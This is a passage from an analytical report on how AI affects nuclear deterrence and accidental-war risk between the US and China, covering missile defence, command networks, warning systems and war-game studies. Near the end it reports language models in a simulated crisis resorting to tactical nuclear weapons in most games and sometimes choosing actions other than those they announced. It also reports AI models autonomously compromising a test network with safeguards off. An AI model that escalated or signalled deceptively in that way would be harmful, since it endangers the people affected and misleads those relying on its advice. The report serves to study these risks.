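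The actual programme, Golden Dome, is far from either. Trump said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and take three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, now says $185 billion over ten years. He describes two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due by 2028, would link existing systems to protect against attacks by smaller states and surprise attacks on American leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed energy weapons. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for the space interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027.

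If the first stage did only what Guetlein describes, it might make a crisis safer, because leaders who expect to survive have less reason to hurry. But Chinese planners have no assurance that it would stop there.

A lack of funding may stop Golden Dome sooner. Almost all the programme's funding comes through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate majority pass spending without the other party's votes. At a hearing in September, Senator Angus King concluded from the cost estimates that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards" (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). In November, the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee sharply cut the $17 billion request in its draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The White House has asked Congress to allow $5 billion more under a temporary budget (Aviation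 Week, *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*).

### Delaying the order to fire

An attacker might also try to disrupt NC3, the networks through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Pimpale thinks AI-assisted cyberattacks are unlikely to take over warning systems but could slow them or make officers doubt them. Winter-Levy sees an attack on NC3 mainly as a way to buy time, perhaps enough to find and destroy more of the surviving weapons. Disrupting NC3 would not itself destroy any missiles, so it would help little without the rest of the attack.

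The attacker could not rehearse on the real network, because a rival that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker could practice on a replica, but the replica would be only as accurate as its knowledge of some of the most secret systems in the world, and the rival might change those systems at any time. The attacker would also have to keep its access undetected for months or years, and that access would then have to work on the day of the attack.

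Governments plan for losing contact with their nuclear forces. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, and some of the world's command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Lalwani, a lawyer who worked on technology policy at the White House, points to Britain's "letters of last resort", sealed instructions from the prime minister that submarine commanders open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. When a country has such arrangements, silencing its leaders could cause the launch that the attacker wanted to prevent.

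China may be more vulnerable to delay than Britain, because its missile units must wait for a formal order and most of its warheads are in storage. China could loosen those rules, but that would increase the risk of unauthorised or mistaken use.

AI systems have become much better at breaking into computer networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no planted weaknesses, and the median cost for the newer model was $168. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

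This is strong evidence of general progress, but it does not show that AI could break into a nuclear command system. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. People monitor nuclear networks, which run on varied and sometimes very old equipment and have backups that use different technology or none. Their owners can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. Still, the result gives governments a good reason to check these systems soon, because even a year-old judgment of their safety may be out of date.

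### Adapting in time

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, mainly because rivals would respond, often with cheap measures that do not require equally good AI. They also stress that other countries would notice preparations such as putting thousands of interceptors into orbit or spreading sensors across the oceans, and would have years to react.

That visibility is a problem for Pimpale's scenario. He thinks a strike would be easiest without warning in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. But a rival that had watched the United States build a shield for years would probably not leave them there. He accepts that a shield suits an open bid for superiority better than a secret plan. If the bid were open, he thinks the rival might give in without a fight, although it would also have the most time to stop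 the shield from working.

Even if all the necessary systems were built, a president would have to order a huge nuclear attack based on a plan that nobody had ever tried. Lalwani and Winter-Levy note that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders did not want another war and did not think the public would accept one. The precedent is imperfect, since the United States then had few bombs and no long-range missiles, but it suggests that leaders need more than a military advantage to decide to attack.

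They make an exception for cases where AI advances faster than rivals can adapt. A leader could then have months or years in which the other side's defences were out of date. Pimpale thinks something like this is likely, because the country with better AI would also respond to each countermeasure faster. He estimates that a leader could reach this position two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead, and allows three to five years for building the missile defences.

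Measured AI progress has been very fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. Pimpale expected AI to handle tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. His forecast was for a higher success rate, but the software part still looks years too slow.

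At that pace, three years would bring ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase. That would turn 27 hours into about 14 years of one person's full-time work. A trend extrapolated that far is not very reliable, but it is enough to make a plan based on today's AI look risky. The Pentagon hopes to fly its first space interceptors and finish linking its existing systems in roughly the same period.

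However, METR's figures provide little evidence of how fast a country can build factories, launch satellites or train crews. China has to do these things to protect its weapons, as does the United States to threaten them. China has built hundreds of silos since 2020, so it can adapt on the timescale that Pimpale allows for a missile shield. AI would upset this balance if it sped up construction in the United States but not in China.

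That would take a larger lead than the present one, which Pimpale put at about seven months. At METR's rate, a seven-month lead means nearly a fourfold difference in task length. If the doubling time were seven months, the same lead would mean only a twofold difference, so a short lead matters more when progress is faster. But China would have its own advanced AI to help it respond. For this reason, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that assumes far more powerful AI, concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent. According to the essay, Russia is in more danger because it has no comparable AI industry and could not make the same use of the time its weapons gave it.

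An advance that China would not see is more worrying. Winter-Levy points out that the United States could suddenly become much better at analysing intelligence it already collects, without launching or building anything. Chinese commanders might then keep relying on hiding places that no longer worked. Such a breakthrough would help the United States find weapons, but it would still need missile defences to intercept any missiles that escaped a strike, and China could see those defences being built.

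## How fear of a first strike could make accidental war more likely

If the officers who protect China's launchers wrongly assume that American tracking software doesn't work, China could lose its ability to retaliate. That looks far worse than spending money and taking risks to counter software that doesn't work, so a careful officer prepares for a capability that may not exist. Pimpale expects governments to react this way before anyone has built the satellites and interceptors he describes, by expanding their arsenals, shortening the time for decisions and depending more on launch on warning.

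China's reactions to the fear of a U.S. first strike are dangerous in themselves because they change where its weapons are, who controls them and how long leaders have to check a report of an attack. China could react this way even if the United States had no working means of destroying its nuclear forces in a first strike and did not want one.

### What frightened governments do with their weapons

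China's simplest response would be to disperse its launchers from their garrisons, whose locations the United States largely knows. The launchers would also need warheads, most of which are in regional depots and a central store in the Qinling mountains, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Special units would have to take them to the missiles by road and rail. China told other governments in April 2026 that it raises its alert level under a nuclear threat to deter the enemy, so it presumably wants the enemy to notice. But American satellites would photograph much the same convoys whether China was preparing to retaliate or to fire first. Washington could mistake preparations to retaliate for preparations to strike first, and it would have little time to think, since an attack on the launchers would work best before they scattered.

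Dispersal also exposes nuclear weapons to ordinary accidents. In the 1960s the United States kept some B-52s in the air with hydrogen bombs aboard so that a surprise attack could not destroy every bomber on the ground. One collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and another crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Conventional explosives in several of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion. The Air Force ended the flights after the Thule crash.

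If satellites pass overhead more often, launchers have to move and hide faster. Chinese state television showed crews practising this in October 2026, in a report republished as 凤凰网's *东风-26夜间拉动，最新演练画面曝光* (2026) ("DF-26 Night Move: Footage of Latest Drill Revealed"). During an unannounced night move, a DF-26 unit learned that a radar satellite would pass over in ten minutes, and its commander ordered the crews to hide. Later the drill simulated a crew member's death, and a substitute took over. According to Kristensen and colleagues, some launcher drivers also learn to fire the missile. This training keeps a damaged unit working, but in a real crisis it could leave tired people doing unfamiliar jobs in the dark. The likely accident is a crash or a mistake in procedure, involving a missile that might be carrying a nuclear warhead.

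Crews who fear that the enemy is listening also stay off the radio. This makes it harder for their leaders to correct a false report or cancel an order, and the crews may take a long silence to mean that the capital has been destroyed. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its crew was out of contact with Moscow and could not check whether war had started. One officer later said that the captain thought it might have and wanted to ready his nuclear torpedo until others calmed him down, though historians dispute the details.

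A government that expects to lose contact with its forces may turn to pre-delegation, which authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach their leaders. President Eisenhower secretly did this for some American commanders in the late 1950s. Pre-delegation makes killing the leadership less useful to an attacker, but it also lets a frightened or mistaken commander start a nuclear war. There is no public evidence that China has done this. Xi has removed two commanders of the missile force in his anti-corruption campaign, and a leader who distrusts his generals that much seems unlikely to give them launch authority.

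Another response is to attack the systems used to find the weapons. China is probably developing jammers for use against imaging radar satellites, which would protect weapons on the ground, according to the US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). Pimpale writes that a country falling behind might also sabotage its rival's AI training or supply chains. Jiang is particularly worried about jamming and lasers, because their effects are reversible and the victim may not know who is responsible, so they are tempting ways to probe an opponent in a crisis. If American radar satellites could no longer image western China, officers in Washington would have to decide whether China was protecting its launchers or preparing to use them.

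Launch on warning protects silos, which cannot move. The accident it invites is a launch in response to a false alarm.

### What an alarm tells a leader

Suppose a warning system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without an attack. These numbers, and the ones that follow, are illustrative, since no government publishes the real ones. How seriously leaders should take an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm sounded.

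In calm times they might put the chance of an attack on any given day at 1 in 10,000. Over 10 million such days, there would be 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 999 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 999 of the 10,998 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean about a 9% chance of attack.

Now suppose the leaders start to believe that a rival can find their weapons and may be about to strike, and they raise their estimate to 1 in 100. By the same arithmetic, 99,900 of 109,800 alarms would be real, so the same alarm from the same sensor would now mean about a 91% chance of attack.

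If the danger really has risen to 1 in 100, the leaders are right to be more afraid. Accidental war becomes more likely when their fear rises but the danger does not. The leaders then think ten in eleven alarms are real, when ten in eleven are still false. With these numbers, the chance of at least one false alarm during a 30-day crisis is about 3%.

A second sensor of the same quality, such as a ground radar, helps a great deal if it has time to work. This is the chance that an attack is under way after the first sensor has raised an alarm:

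| What the second sensor reports | Calm leaders (1 in 10,000) | Frightened leaders (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 9% | 91% |
| No attack | 0.01% | 1% |
| An attack, with independent errors | 99% | 99.99% |
| An attack, but a tenth of false alarms affect both sensors | 50% | 99% |

If radar detects nothing after a satellite alarm, even frightened leaders' estimate of the chance of a real attack falls from 91% back to 1%, so anything that rushes them past this check is dangerous. Faults that affect both sensors are harder to guard against. In 1979, exercise data reached several command posts at once, and an intruder in a shared network might be able to spread false data in the same way. In the table's last row, two alarms in calm times indicate at most an even chance of a real attack, but frightened leaders would treat them as near certainty.

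Leaders also have to weigh the two possible mistakes. Let *M* be the harm they expect from launching on a false alarm, and *D* the extra harm they expect from waiting if the attack is real. If the probability of a real attack is *p*, launching looks better when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M*. For launching to look better at a probability of 9%, the extra harm from waiting would have to be more than about ten times the harm from a mistaken launch, but at 91% it would only have to be more than about a tenth of that harm.

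*D* is small for a country whose submarines would survive an attack, because it can retaliate the next day, but it may be large for a country that expects to lose all its nuclear forces. Doubt about being able to strike back therefore raises the risk of accidental war in two ways, by making an attack seem more likely and by making it seem more dangerous to wait.

### China's early-warning posture

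The US Department of Defense thinks China made progress in 2024 towards early-warning counterstrike, its version of launch on warning, and will refine and practise it for the rest of the decade. China probably added two infrared warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, for a likely total of five. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which suggests it could launch many silo missiles at short notice. The department believes the missiles in more than 100 of China's new silos are very likely meant to support this kind of launch.

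The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon had reported a similar test in September 2023, and that China's public wording does not confirm the American claim. In September 2026, Beijing acknowledged for the first time what it keeps in its desert silos, according to the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list's *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026). The acknowledgment does not reveal whether the missiles have warheads on them or when China would fire them.

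*Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) argues that China's sensors and command chain are better evidence of a change in its doctrine than its growing number of warheads. The sensors and command chain are certainly more relevant to accidents. But sensors show only what China could do, and no outsider has seen the standing orders that would settle the question. China's April 2026 statement promises a counterstrike if the country "suffers a nuclear attack", which most readers would take to mean after an explosion. Kristensen and colleagues point out that China has for decades had silo missiles that it would arm in a crisis and try to launch before an attack destroyed them, so the new equipment may be an improvement to an existing plan.

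China is also spending on ways to survive an attack, which would make a fast launch less necessary. Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026) reported for Reuters, in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, that satellite images show a sprawling network of military sites near the silos, including dozens of concrete pads. In the version FBC News carried, Alexander Neill of the Pacific Forum, a think tank in Hawaii, told Reuters that the construction covers thousands of square kilometres beyond the silo fields. If mobile launchers could use those pads, an attacker would have many more places to watch.

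An attacker gains little by aiming at silos that fast launch will have emptied before its warheads arrive, and both Washington and Moscow defend their own postures as stabilising for this reason. But fast launch also leaves less time to decide. A missile from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away could arrive in ten minutes, by Pimpale's estimate, and the satellite alert would take up three or four of them. That would leave six or seven minutes for radar to confirm the attack, for Xi to decide and for crews to carry out the order. An attack launched from the United States itself would leave about 26 minutes.

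The risk of a mistaken launch is greatest in a crisis, when crews have fitted stored warheads to missiles and leaders are most likely to believe that an attack is coming.

### When a conventional war reaches nuclear forces

A war over Taiwan could create such a crisis without anyone planning it. Nuclear and conventional forces share bases, satellites or networks, so an attack on one also hits the other. Scholars disagree about how far this sharing, known as entanglement, would endanger China's deterrent and how Chinese leaders would react.

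In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined how an American air and naval campaign would affect China's nuclear forces. The United States would attack submarines, missile bases, air defences and command networks to win the conventional war. Talmadge concluded that these attacks would threaten much, but not all, of China's nuclear arsenal. She gave more weight to what Chinese leaders would believe. During a war, they might decide that Washington was trying to destroy their nuclear deterrent, and limited nuclear use might seem the least bad choice.

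James Acton, who opposes counterforce, examined command systems in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). American satellites that detect nuclear missiles, for example, can also help defend against conventional ones, so an enemy has a reason to attack them in a conventional war. Washington might take such an attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. It might also fear that it was about to lose the sensors it needed to limit damage, and act while it still had them. Either side might worry that its forces would not survive. In Acton's account, the United States can be afraid too, despite its submarines.

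Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel read Chinese military writing and interviewed Chinese experts for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019). Most of the Chinese experts doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, so they thought leaders would be very reluctant to start one. They were also confident that a conventional war with the United States would stay conventional. American experts worried more about a war becoming nuclear but were more hopeful about limiting it if it did. Cunningham and Fravel concluded that Chinese confidence might stop leaders from noticing the danger in time, and that a war could then escalate very quickly.

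In *Assessing China–U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022), Wu Riqiang judged the risk of such escalation extremely low, though not zero, provided both sides showed restraint. His model of China's past ability to strike back was pessimistic, but here he found that most of China's nuclear force would survive conventional attacks not aimed at it, and that leaders would probably keep a minimum of emergency communication with it. China's command system also puts preventing unauthorised launches ahead of making sure that every order gets through.

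China's forces have changed since Talmadge and Wu did their calculations. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the three silo fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, so a conventional campaign is less likely to destroy much of the arsenal by mistake. This strengthens Wu's argument that the arsenal would survive. But the DF-26, which an American commander would badly want to destroy, now appears to be China's only medium- or intermediate-range missile with a nuclear role. China also has warning satellites that it could lose in a war, and Acton's mechanism depends on losses of that kind. If China moves warheads from central storage to the missiles, it will lose some of the tight control that Wu relied on.

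Newer evidence also weakens part of the case for expecting Chinese restraint. Cunningham and Fravel noted that China had no tactical nuclear weapons and no clear plans for limited use, but the US Department of Defense now thinks China is probably pursuing warheads below 10 kilotons for limited counterstrikes. The department also sees a risk of unintended escalation because China apparently wants to use its nuclear forces to keep others out of a conventional war while still promising no first use. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have privately told outsiders that China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces, which is the situation Talmadge feared.

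Taken together, the four studies suggest that a conventional campaign is unlikely to disarm China. But Chinese leaders would decide whether to disperse warheads or prepare to fire based on what they believed during the campaign, and the studies offer much less assurance about that.

### Progress that a rival cannot count

In 1960 many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, a supposed lead known as the "missile gap." By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Americans could discover the mistake because missiles are large and sit on the ground, where satellites can photograph them.

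Satellite images don't show software improvements, so a Chinese analyst who counts American hardware could miss a real advance. China could just as easily overestimate American capabilities. Early in a war, for example, an American missile might destroy two launchers because an informant gave away their position. Chinese commanders who don't know about the informant, but know that the United States is ahead in AI, may conclude that software has found their whole force. Jiang warns that either side could overestimate or underestimate the other's gains from AI. Some experts already believe that AI favours the attacker so strongly that whoever strikes first wins, and Jiang asks whether the two governments could accept this view.

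Washington would find it hard to correct this. If its software worked, Washington would keep quiet so that China did not change its hiding places. If the software failed, Washington might still keep quiet, since China's uncertainty could be useful. Beijing could therefore learn almost nothing from the silence. An American official could deny having the capability, but could not prove the denial without revealing secret methods. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the related point that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a weapon system is.

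### Whether confidence makes governments careful

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* after two years as a Pentagon official, thinks that the more confident nuclear powers are that they could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely they should be to adopt AI in dangerous ways that speed up escalation. American officials, who can rely on submarines to retaliate, have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, and Horowitz suspects that vulnerable powers such as North Korea or Pakistan might find automation tempting too. He also expects fear of losing a fast conventional war to push governments towards launch on warning and pre-delegation.

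This would be fairly good news about China's buildup, because a larger force should make Beijing more confident. Kristensen and colleagues similarly suggest that Chinese leaders who worried less about survival might be less likely to overreact.

The histories of the US and Chinese nuclear forces fit the idea badly, at least if it applies to nuclear risks in general and not only to AI. The United States has the most secure second strike in the world, yet it has kept the ability to launch on warning for decades. By Wu's calculations, China lacked an assured second strike for decades, yet it took few risks of this kind. It stored its warheads and was prepared to retaliate late. It is now moving towards faster launch even as its force becomes harder to destroy.

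Warning satellites and silos take years to build, so a defender of the thesis could argue that today's equipment reflects past fears. That may be right, and if so, China should become less interested in fast launch as its confidence in retaliation grows. But the older history suggests that this interest also depends on whether leaders think an attack is likely. Zhang ties the size of China's force to its leaders' view of their main adversary, and traces that pattern back to the 1960s. In the terms used above, a vulnerable arsenal raises *D*, but *p* can stay low while nobody expects an attack. China now has a stronger arsenal and, in its leaders' eyes, a more threatening opponent, and it is hard to know which will matter more.

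Horowitz also sets out the case that fear might make leaders careful. Leaders want to keep control over escalation and armed forces want systems that work, so a known danger of accidents gives both a reason to go slowly. War plans already allow for conventional defeat, so losing quickly need not cause panic.

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American intelligence officer, advised against raising the American alert level. President Reagan was surprised to learn that Soviet leaders might really fear an attack, and in January 1984 he spoke publicly about reducing the danger of war. The historian Simon Miles doubts that Soviet leaders ever thought an attack was imminent. Fear of war still seems to have made Reagan more cautious,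 but this took months. During the exercise, much depended on Perroots, and an official American review concluded in 1990 that he had acted on instinct, without guidance.

A leader who fears nuclear war has a reason to wait, but the same leader can also fear losing the arsenal by waiting. In peacetime, cautious governments have time to set up hotlines, adopt safer procedures and reconsider decisions. In the ten minutes after an alarm, a leader's caution has to compete with the belief that the weapons are about to be destroyed. Caution is therefore a good reason to doubt that either government will rush into a reckless nuclear posture, but a weaker reason to expect leaders to stay calm once one government has such a posture and a war has begun.

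### Why nobody has a reliable probability

No nuclear war has begun by accident since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949. If the chance were the same every year, 77 years without such a war would rule out an annual chance above roughly 4% at the usual 95% confidence level, but would be consistent with much lower chances, such as 0.01%. The chance of at least one accidental war over the next 30 years would be about 70% at 4% a year and 0.3% at 0.01% a year.

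The record also involves different countries and equipment. China has never operated a large force ready to launch on warning, let alone during a war with the United States in which both sides used AI to look for each other's weapons. Horowitz acknowledges that militaries are too early in their use of AI for anyone to test the competing arguments about it.

Counting near misses is less useful for estimating the risk of accidental war than it seems. Many are probably still secret, and nobody knows how close the public ones came to war. The same incident can also support opposite conclusions. For example, people who think luck ended the 1983 alarm will expect the next one to be very dangerous, but others credit training and backup sensors and conclude that the system worked.

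An analyst could instead multiply the probabilities of five steps: a crisis, a false alarm, a leader who believes it, an order to launch, and a launch. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 243. The steps also depend on one another, because the same fear that puts forces on alert also makes leaders believe an alarm.

Claims about what raises or lowers the risk of accidental war are easier to defend than estimates of its size. Nobody can say what the yearly risk is, but a second sensor with independent errors lowers the chance of launching on a false alarm whatever that risk is, and so does every extra minute to consult it.

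## AI in nuclear warning and advice, and the promises to keep humans in control

AI could give a leader more minutes to check an alarm, but it could also make two sensors fail together if the same software reads both. The effect depends on where a government uses AI between the first detection of a missile and the order to fire. The promises Washington and Beijing have made to each other mostly concern the order itself, which neither seems tempted to leave to a machine.

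### Where AI could enter

Governments could use AI in five ways. It could analyse satellite and radar data to judge whether a signal is a missile, and summarise intelligence for officials who have no time to read all of it. It could also help officers prepare the options a president chooses from, and look for intruders in NC3 networks. Finally, it could hold launch authority, meaning it could fire without a human order.

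Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, searched official documents, technical journals and industry reports for signs of such uses. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that American agencies are trying out language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These are the most relevant public signs:

| Use | United States | China |
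|---|---|---|
| Sensor analysis | Strategic Command wants AI in its nuclear systems | A state missile company has worked since 2015 on AI that combines data from several radars |
| Intelligence summaries | Federal agencies are testing language models | A military unit ordered software that processes text in several languages |
| Option planning | The Pentagon is running trials in command and decision support | The army bought a machine learning platform for decisions and modelling |
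| Network defence | The same Pentagon trials cover cyber security | The military reportedly bought an AI system for detecting cyber threats in 2020 |
| Launch authority | No public sign, and policy requires a human | No public sign |

Most of this is weak evidence about nuclear forces. The Chinese contracts were for general military purposes, and Saalman often infers a nuclear use from what a system could do. For example, AI may help the crews of China's nuclear-capable H-6N bomber decide quickly, but nobody has publicly described such a system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Ordinary procurement offices are therefore probably not buying AI for nuclear decisions, although China's leaders would be unlikely to advertise for it publicly.

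The American evidence is mostly about intentions. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions and that there were opportunities to bring it into the nuclear systems. Six months later Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said he saw no evidence that any nuclear power intended to put AI directly into NC3. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Cotton meant supporting software and Shanahan meant the core of the system. Shanahan did think AI was almost certain to enter the systems around that core.

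Militaries already use AI for targeting in conventional war. During the 2026 war with Iran, according to AI Frontiers, AI helped American and Israeli forces track targets and assign weapons to them, and American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. In a war over Taiwan, the same kind of software might list a DF-26 launcher as a conventional target even if its missile carried a nuclear warhead.

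### How AI could add errors, and how it could remove them

Nobody has ever detected a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train warning software on simulated ones. The software would then be untested against anything the simulations left out, which could be something as ordinary as the sunlight that triggered a false alarm from Soviet satellites in 1983.

Ordinary days provide plenty of real data, but it takes many years of it to show that false alarms are rare. If a system runs for *T* years without a false alarm, developers can rule out only rates above roughly 3/*T* a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would therefore need about 30 years of recordings without a false alarm to show that the system raises fewer than one a decade. They might get these by replaying old satellite data. But no archive covers the situation in which an error would matter most, a war between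 the United States and China with conventional missiles in the air and both sides jamming satellites.

An enemy could also feed the software false signals or tamper with its training data. So could a third party that wanted to start a war between the other two. AI Frontiers notes that making AI resistant to this kind of manipulation has proved very difficult, even as its abilities have grown.

AI could also weaken the rule that two independent kinds of sensor must detect an attack. If one program combines the satellite and radar data into a single verdict, a fault in that program affects both checks, but officers might see the same screen as they would after two independent alarms. Governments could avoid this by having separate teams build the software for each sensor and by letting officers see the raw data. NORAD officers ended the 1979 false alarm by checking the raw data.

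People make errors too, especially when they are tired or badly trained. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If AI produced the first alert two minutes sooner, China would have eight or nine minutes, instead of six or seven, to confirm and answer a missile from a nearby submarine, roughly a third more. For a missile launched from the United States, adding two minutes to the 26 available would matter much less.

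Some Chinese scholars hope that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rivals don't trust each other. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report that made this argument but also expressed concern that American reconnaissance would find China's launchers. One satellite network could do both, since images that show a rival is not preparing to attack can also show where its missiles are.

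Earlier detection would help leaders only if they used the extra minutes to check that the warning was real. A government that had thought it had too little time to launch on warning might instead adopt that policy once it could detect attacks sooner, and its leaders would then have less time to decide than before.

### Too much trust and too little

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that used a simulated flight. Some participants monitored the instruments alone, while others had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people without the aid did better. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

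This is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. The experiment tested human attention, which has not improved since 1999, although software has improved enormously. Its participants were people in a simulator, not warning officers, who drill for years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz gives a military example from 2003, when American Patriot air defence units fired on friendly forces after trusting the system's mistaken identification.

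An AI aid that reduces false alarms can therefore make the warning system as a whole worse. Suppose a warning network produces 100 false alarms over a long period, and a watchful officer catches 90 of them, so ten reach the country's leaders. An AI aid then halves the false alarms to 50, but the officer relaxes and catches only half of those, so 25 reach the leaders. In general, if the aid cuts false alarms to a fraction *f* of their previous number, and the share that gets past the officer rises from *m* to *n*, the leaders see more false alarms than before whenever *fn* is greater than *m*.

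If the aid removed nine-tenths of the false alarms, though, only ten would remain, and an officer who caught none of them would do no worse than the watchful officer without the aid. Over-trust is most dangerous when software is reliable enough to make people less watchful but doesn't remove enough false alarms to offset the ones they miss.

Horowitz describes a similar pattern in three stages. When a technology is new, people expect too much of it and are prone to automation bias. After it disappoints them, they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their trust comes to match what it can do, which he calls calibration. He thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for strategic stability, because overconfident governments might rely on AI for warning or take chances in a crisis.

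Officers might also trust the software too little and ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz compares them to the Union generals in the American Civil War, who kept their soldiers using muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available.

He calls the stages notional, and different people can be at different stages at once. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to be overconfident, so training should help.

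Warning officers seem less likely to reach the third stage. Drivers learn when to distrust a navigation app because it sometimes sends them the wrong way. A warning officer may serve an entire career without seeing a real attack, and developers may replace the software before its faults are known. Horowitz allows that slightly too much distrust might be a useful hedge in missile warning. Petrov's decision in 1983 is a good example, since he doubted the satellites partly because they were new.

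### What the "95%" counts

In February 2026, news outlets reported that AI models had resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

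On each turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both players moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the player with the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A player with a large enough lead won the game. Otherwise play continued for up to 40 turns or, in 12 of the games, until a deadline set by the scenario.

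A nuclear-level move also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more aggressive than the model had chosen. The opponent saw only the result and could not tell that it was unintended.

The 95% is the share of games, 20 out of 21, in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. It does not mean that 95% of the models' decisions were nuclear, or that 95% of games ended in all-out war. The study's percentages imply that 32 of the 42 players used tactical nuclear weapons. A separate 95% figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals.

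All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. The study's totals include these accidents, so some of the tactical nuclear use may also have been accidental.

The game's rules probably explain much of the result. A cautious player lost territory to an aggressive one, and no model had to answer to voters or had family in a target city. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Payne finds this puzzling, but it is less so in a game where a player who backs down mostly just loses points, although real leaders also fear looking weak.

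The effect of deadlines is more relevant to nuclear warning. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate their effects. Still, a government that tested an AI adviser only in exercises without deadlines might learn little about what the adviser would recommend when leaders had ten minutes to decide.

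Newer models have replaced all three, and Payne stresses that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The study is best read as a warning about the advice such models might give.

### What people did in similar games

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University, has studied how people handle such crises. (She is not the Schneider who wants to upload more American warheads.) In a 2024 study, she, Max Lamparth and others compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models also did not reflect meaningful differences between the people involved.

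*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 paper by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes an earlier war game with 580 human players and no language models. The researchers varied whether teams had a secret way into the rival's nuclear command network and whether each team's own network was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked gave teams no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence in their own cyber weapon was more dangerous, because it encouraged aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Teams with vulnerable networks also leaned towards pre-delegation or automation.

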